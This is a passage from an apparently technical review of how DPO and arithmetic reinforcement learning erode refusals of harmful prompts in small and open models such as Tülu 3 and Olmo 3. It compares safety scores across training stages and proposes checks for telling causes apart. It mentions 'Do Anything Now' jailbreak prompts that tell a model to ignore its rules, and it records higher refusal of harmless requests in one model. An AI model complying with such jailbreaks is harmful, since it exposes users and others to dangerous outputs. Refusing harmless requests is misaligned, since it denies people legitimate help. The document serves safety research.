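The safety text reduced the loss but fell far short of preventing it, and it worked better when it came last. In a model trained on both safety text and filtered web text, refusals on AdvBench fell by 2.6 points if the safety text came second and 12.7 points if it came first. Filtered web text and mathematics gave no protection on their own, but educational text helped on some tests.

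The safety text preserved a general tendency to refuse. The safety-text model also refused more harmless requests than the web-text model, and a separate classifier showed at most a weak difference in how harmful the two models' answers were. The main refusal counts came from searching for ten stock phrases near the start of each answer. This method is crude, but its results matched WildGuard's, a model trained to recognize refusals, on 97–99% of answers.

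Lowering the learning rate to $2\times10^{-7}$ reduced the loss of refusals in both models, as did using less preference data. When the researchers repeated DPO with about 20,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote for the better of two models' answers, refusals fell by 9.1 points in the web-text model and 6.8 in the safety-text model. That run had about 160 updates, compared with 469 for UltraFeedback. The web-text model lost about 6 points per 100 updates with Chatbot Arena and 7 with UltraFeedback, so the shorter training could explain most of the difference.

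These models were very weak, which limits how far the numbers apply to others. After DPO, they scored about 25% on MMLU, no better than random guessing on its four-choice questions. The researchers also ran the experiment from a version of OLMo-2-1B with about 4 trillion tokens of pretraining. After DPO, its web-text copy still refused 85% of harmful prompts on average, compared with about 57% for the earlier version, and the safety text no longer made a clear difference. Refusals learned by a more fully trained model may survive general preference training better. The effect also appeared in Pythia-1B, another small model at a similarly early stage, where refusals fell by 25.3 points in the web-text copy and 10.5 in the safety-text copy.

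### Arithmetic training had the same effect

The researchers also replaced DPO with reinforcement learning on arithmetic. They used GRPO, in which the model generates several answers to each problem and training favours those that score better than the others. The task was to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and a program checked the answers.

Both models learned to solve about 59% of the problems, up from almost none, but refusals of harmful prompts fell by 16.9 points in the web-text model and 6.1 in the safety-text model. On a second task, combining given numbers to reach a target, refusals fell by 18.2 and 10.5 points.

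Likelihood displacement, as Razin and colleagues define it, cannot explain these losses, because this training had no preference pairs and so no chosen responses that could lose probability. More likely, learning arithmetic changed parameters that the refusals also depended on.

The DPO runs might have lost refusals in the same way, but the study does not establish a mechanism. DPO changed the parameters of the web-text and safety-text models by almost exactly the same amount, so the safety text did not work simply by making the model harder to change. The researchers also found no clear difference along an internal direction associated with refusal.

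### Safety scores of open models by training stage

Much larger models have also lost some safety during general preference training, though usually less. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison et al., 2024) describes chat models that the Allen Institute built on Meta's Llama 3.1, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch et al., 2025) describes a later family that the institute trained from scratch. Both reports give safety scores after SFT, DPO and a final stage of reinforcement learning. The Olmo 3 family includes Instruct models, which answer directly, and Think models, which write out their reasoning first.

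| Model | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 |

Scores fell by 2.2 to 5.9 points during DPO in all three Tülu models and the larger Instruct model, and rose slightly in the other three models. Each score is an average over six tests, two of which also reward the model for answering harmless prompts, so a model can lose many refusals without its score falling much.

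For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues collected answers from a pool of models, including their own SFT model. GPT-4o rated each answer for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, but not for harmlessness. About 15% of the prompts they list for DPO came from safety datasets. On an unsafe prompt, these ratings could easily favour a compliant answer over a refusal, and DPO would then train the model to comply.

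Most of the Tülu losses were on jailbreaks. On "Do Anything Now" prompts, which tell the model to ignore its rules, the 8B model's score dropped from 88.3 to 69.7 and the 70B model's from 93.7 to 69.0. On HarmBench, a set of mostly plain harmful requests, the 8B model's score fell only from 98.4 to 94.4 and the 70B model's from 98.8 to 97.8.

Ettinger and colleagues built most of their Olmo 3 preference pairs without judging individual answers. They took the chosen response from Qwen3-32B, a fairly strong model, and the rejected one from the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B. For the Instruct models, they added some multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by GPT-4.1. Safety datasets supplied about 10% of the Instruct prompts and 6% of the Think prompts.

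The larger Instruct model had by far the biggest loss on any single test. It refused 83.5% of the harmful jailbreak prompts in WildJailbreak after SFT but only 51.5% after DPO. Over the same stage, the share of harmless WildJailbreak prompts it answered rose from 86.9% to 99.6%. The overall score is an average of six tests and counts these two results as one test, so the 32-point loss of refusals barely shows.

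The chosen responses came from Qwen3-32B, which may explain the lost refusals. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B refused only 25.7% of the same harmful prompts. The DPO data included about 12,400 prompts from the WildJailbreak training set, and if Qwen3-32B answered those in the same way, many of the chosen responses complied with harmful requests. Training Olmo to prefer these responses would then have made it more like Qwen3-32B. The Think models had few of these refusals to lose, since they refused less than a quarter of the harmful WildJailbreak prompts even before DPO.

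This explanation doesn't fit every result. The larger Instruct model's HarmBench score rose from 90.5 to 93.9, even though Qwen3-32B scored only 77.3. The rejected answers from the smaller Qwen model may have been even worse, and DPO may have taught Olmo to avoid them.

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, independently tested the 7B Olmo models on SORRY-Bench and another set of unsafe prompts, AILuminate. They found that DPO increased the share of unsafe answers in both the Instruct and the Think model. In the Instruct model, this share on AILuminate roughly doubled over DPO and reinforcement learning combined, from 4.8% after SFT to 9.8% after the final stage.

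That seems to contradict the slight improvements in Ettinger and colleagues' averages. The two reports are easy to reconcile for the Instruct model. Its refusals of harmful WildJailbreak prompts fell by 8.4 points during DPO, while its answers to harmless ones rose by 8.3, so the two changes nearly cancelled out in the average. The Think model's results are harder to reconcile because it improved on all of Ettinger and colleagues' tests of harmful prompts. The reports used different prompts and judges, which may explain the disagreement.

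### How to tell the two causes apart

A falling refusal rate looks the same whether displacement or general preference data caused it, but the remedies differ. If helpfulness data is weakening refusals, adding examples of refusal is a natural response. If the cause is displacement, adding more pairs of similar refusals could make the problem worse. Four checks help distinguish the two causes.

The simplest way to tell whether likelihood displacement made a model refuse less is to check whether any of the training prompts were unsafe. If none were, DPO had no chosen refusals to displace, and the drop in refusals must be a side effect of training on something else. With datasets that mix safe and unsafe prompts, like those for Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, either explanation is possible.

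If the preference data included unsafe prompts, developers should check whether the chosen responses to them were refusals. When the chosen response complies and the rejected one refuses, DPO is designed to make refusals less likely, so the labelling problem is enough to explain a drop in refusals.

Next, they can measure whether the chosen refusals lost log-probability. They have to average refusals separately, because most pairs in a mixed dataset have nothing to do with safety. A decline is necessary for displacement but doesn't prove that displacement caused the problem, since a model that refuses less for any reason will tend to assign refusals lower probability. The decline could also be harmless, as in the Razin runs where the model refused more often.

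The strongest check is to retrain without the same-type pairs on unsafe prompts. If refusals recover, those pairs were probably responsible. If not, retraining without the general pairs instead would test the other explanation. In both runs, developers should replace the removed pairs with others so that shorter training can't explain a recovery.

The table shows which checks the studies made.

| Study | Unsafe training prompts | Chosen responses to them | Log-probability of chosen refusals | Run without most same-type pairs |
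|---|---|---|---|---|
| Razin and colleagues | All | Mostly refusals | Not separated from other chosen responses, which fell on average | Yes, and refusals rose |
| *Similar Models Learn Differently* | Share not given | Not given | Not measured | No |
| Lambert and colleagues | About 15% of listed prompts | Share of refusals not given | Not given | No |
| Ettinger and colleagues | About 10% (Instruct) or 6% (Think) | Share of refusals not given | Not given | No |

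Only Razin and colleagues came close to making all four checks, but their filtered run involved much less training than the original. *Similar Models Learn Differently* recorded only the average size of log-probability changes on general UltraFeedback pairs, not whether chosen responses became more or less likely. Its DPO results are therefore no evidence of displacement, though they don't rule it out.

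In the Arabic study, every pair for a harmful prompt was contrasting, so pairs of two refusals cannot explain the lost refusals. Either displacement from the contrasting pairs or the pairs for harmless prompts could still explain them.

Outside researchers could make the missing checks on Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, because the Allen Institute has released the preference data and the models from before and after DPO. They could label the chosen responses to unsafe prompts, then run each refusal through both versions of a model to see whether it had become less likely. Only the last check, training again without the same-type pairs, would need a new DPO run. For the 8B Tülu model, DPO took ten hours on eight high-end graphics processors.
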